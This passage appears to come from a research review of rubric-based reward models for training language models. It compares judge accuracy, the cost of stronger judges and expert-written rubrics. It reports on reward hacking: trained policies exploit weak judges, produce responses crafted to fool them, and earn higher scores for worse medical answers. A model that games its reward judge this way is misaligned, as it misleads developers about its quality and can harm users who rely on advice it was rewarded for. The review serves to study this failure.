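A program could check the dose in the bicarbonate answers once a language model had extracted it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, divides the work this way for questions about images. Programs check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train and test its judge. Some criteria are essential, and a response that fails any of these gets zero reward.

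The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 normal responses and 1,000 faulty ones. Without the programs, its accuracy on normal responses hardly changed, from 95.0% to 95.3%. But the rate at which it wrongly credited criteria rose from 11.5% to 15.1% in responses with no final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% in responses designed to fool it.

When the researchers showed the extracting model the correct values, its error rate on responses designed to fool it rose from 18% to 22.4%, because it could copy a value that the response didn't contain. Hiding the values is easy, but an 18% error rate is still high for a long training run.

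Over 1,000 training steps, policies trained this way stayed near their best scores for longer than policies trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Their best average across 15 benchmarks was also 0.8 to 1.7 points higher. These are the longest rubric runs described here, and they showed no general collapse. But most of the questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to medical advice.

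### Is the remaining failure a matter of price?

Cost explains part of the judge error. Yang and colleagues report that their gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every response in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also say that developers choose weak judges partly because better ones are expensive. A developer who can afford a better judge can remove much of the exploitation, at least for a few hundred training steps.

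Cheap judges don't explain the remaining failures. Given the rubric, three of the most capable models available still preferred the trained policy's worse answers. Using them as the training judges would have made the verdicts more accurate but still rewarded the wrong thing. In the clinical study, combining the same verdicts differently raised appropriateness by about 9 to 11 points without a more expensive judge.

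There is only weak evidence that good rubrics are too expensive because experts would have to write them. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8% on HealthBench, slightly below the 35.9% for one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote with a reference answer. HealthBench's own criteria, also written by physicians, put 76% of their weight on what a response should contain. Experts, too, find it easier to list what belongs in a good answer than every way an answer could go wrong.

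These results favor the overoptimization explanation, but they don't show that every rubric reward soon fails. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of weighted sum that damaged medical advice improved both creative writing and other writing. Two judges from different companies, working without a rubric, preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, though they suggest that a writing policy may work extra material into the text, while a medical policy appends it.
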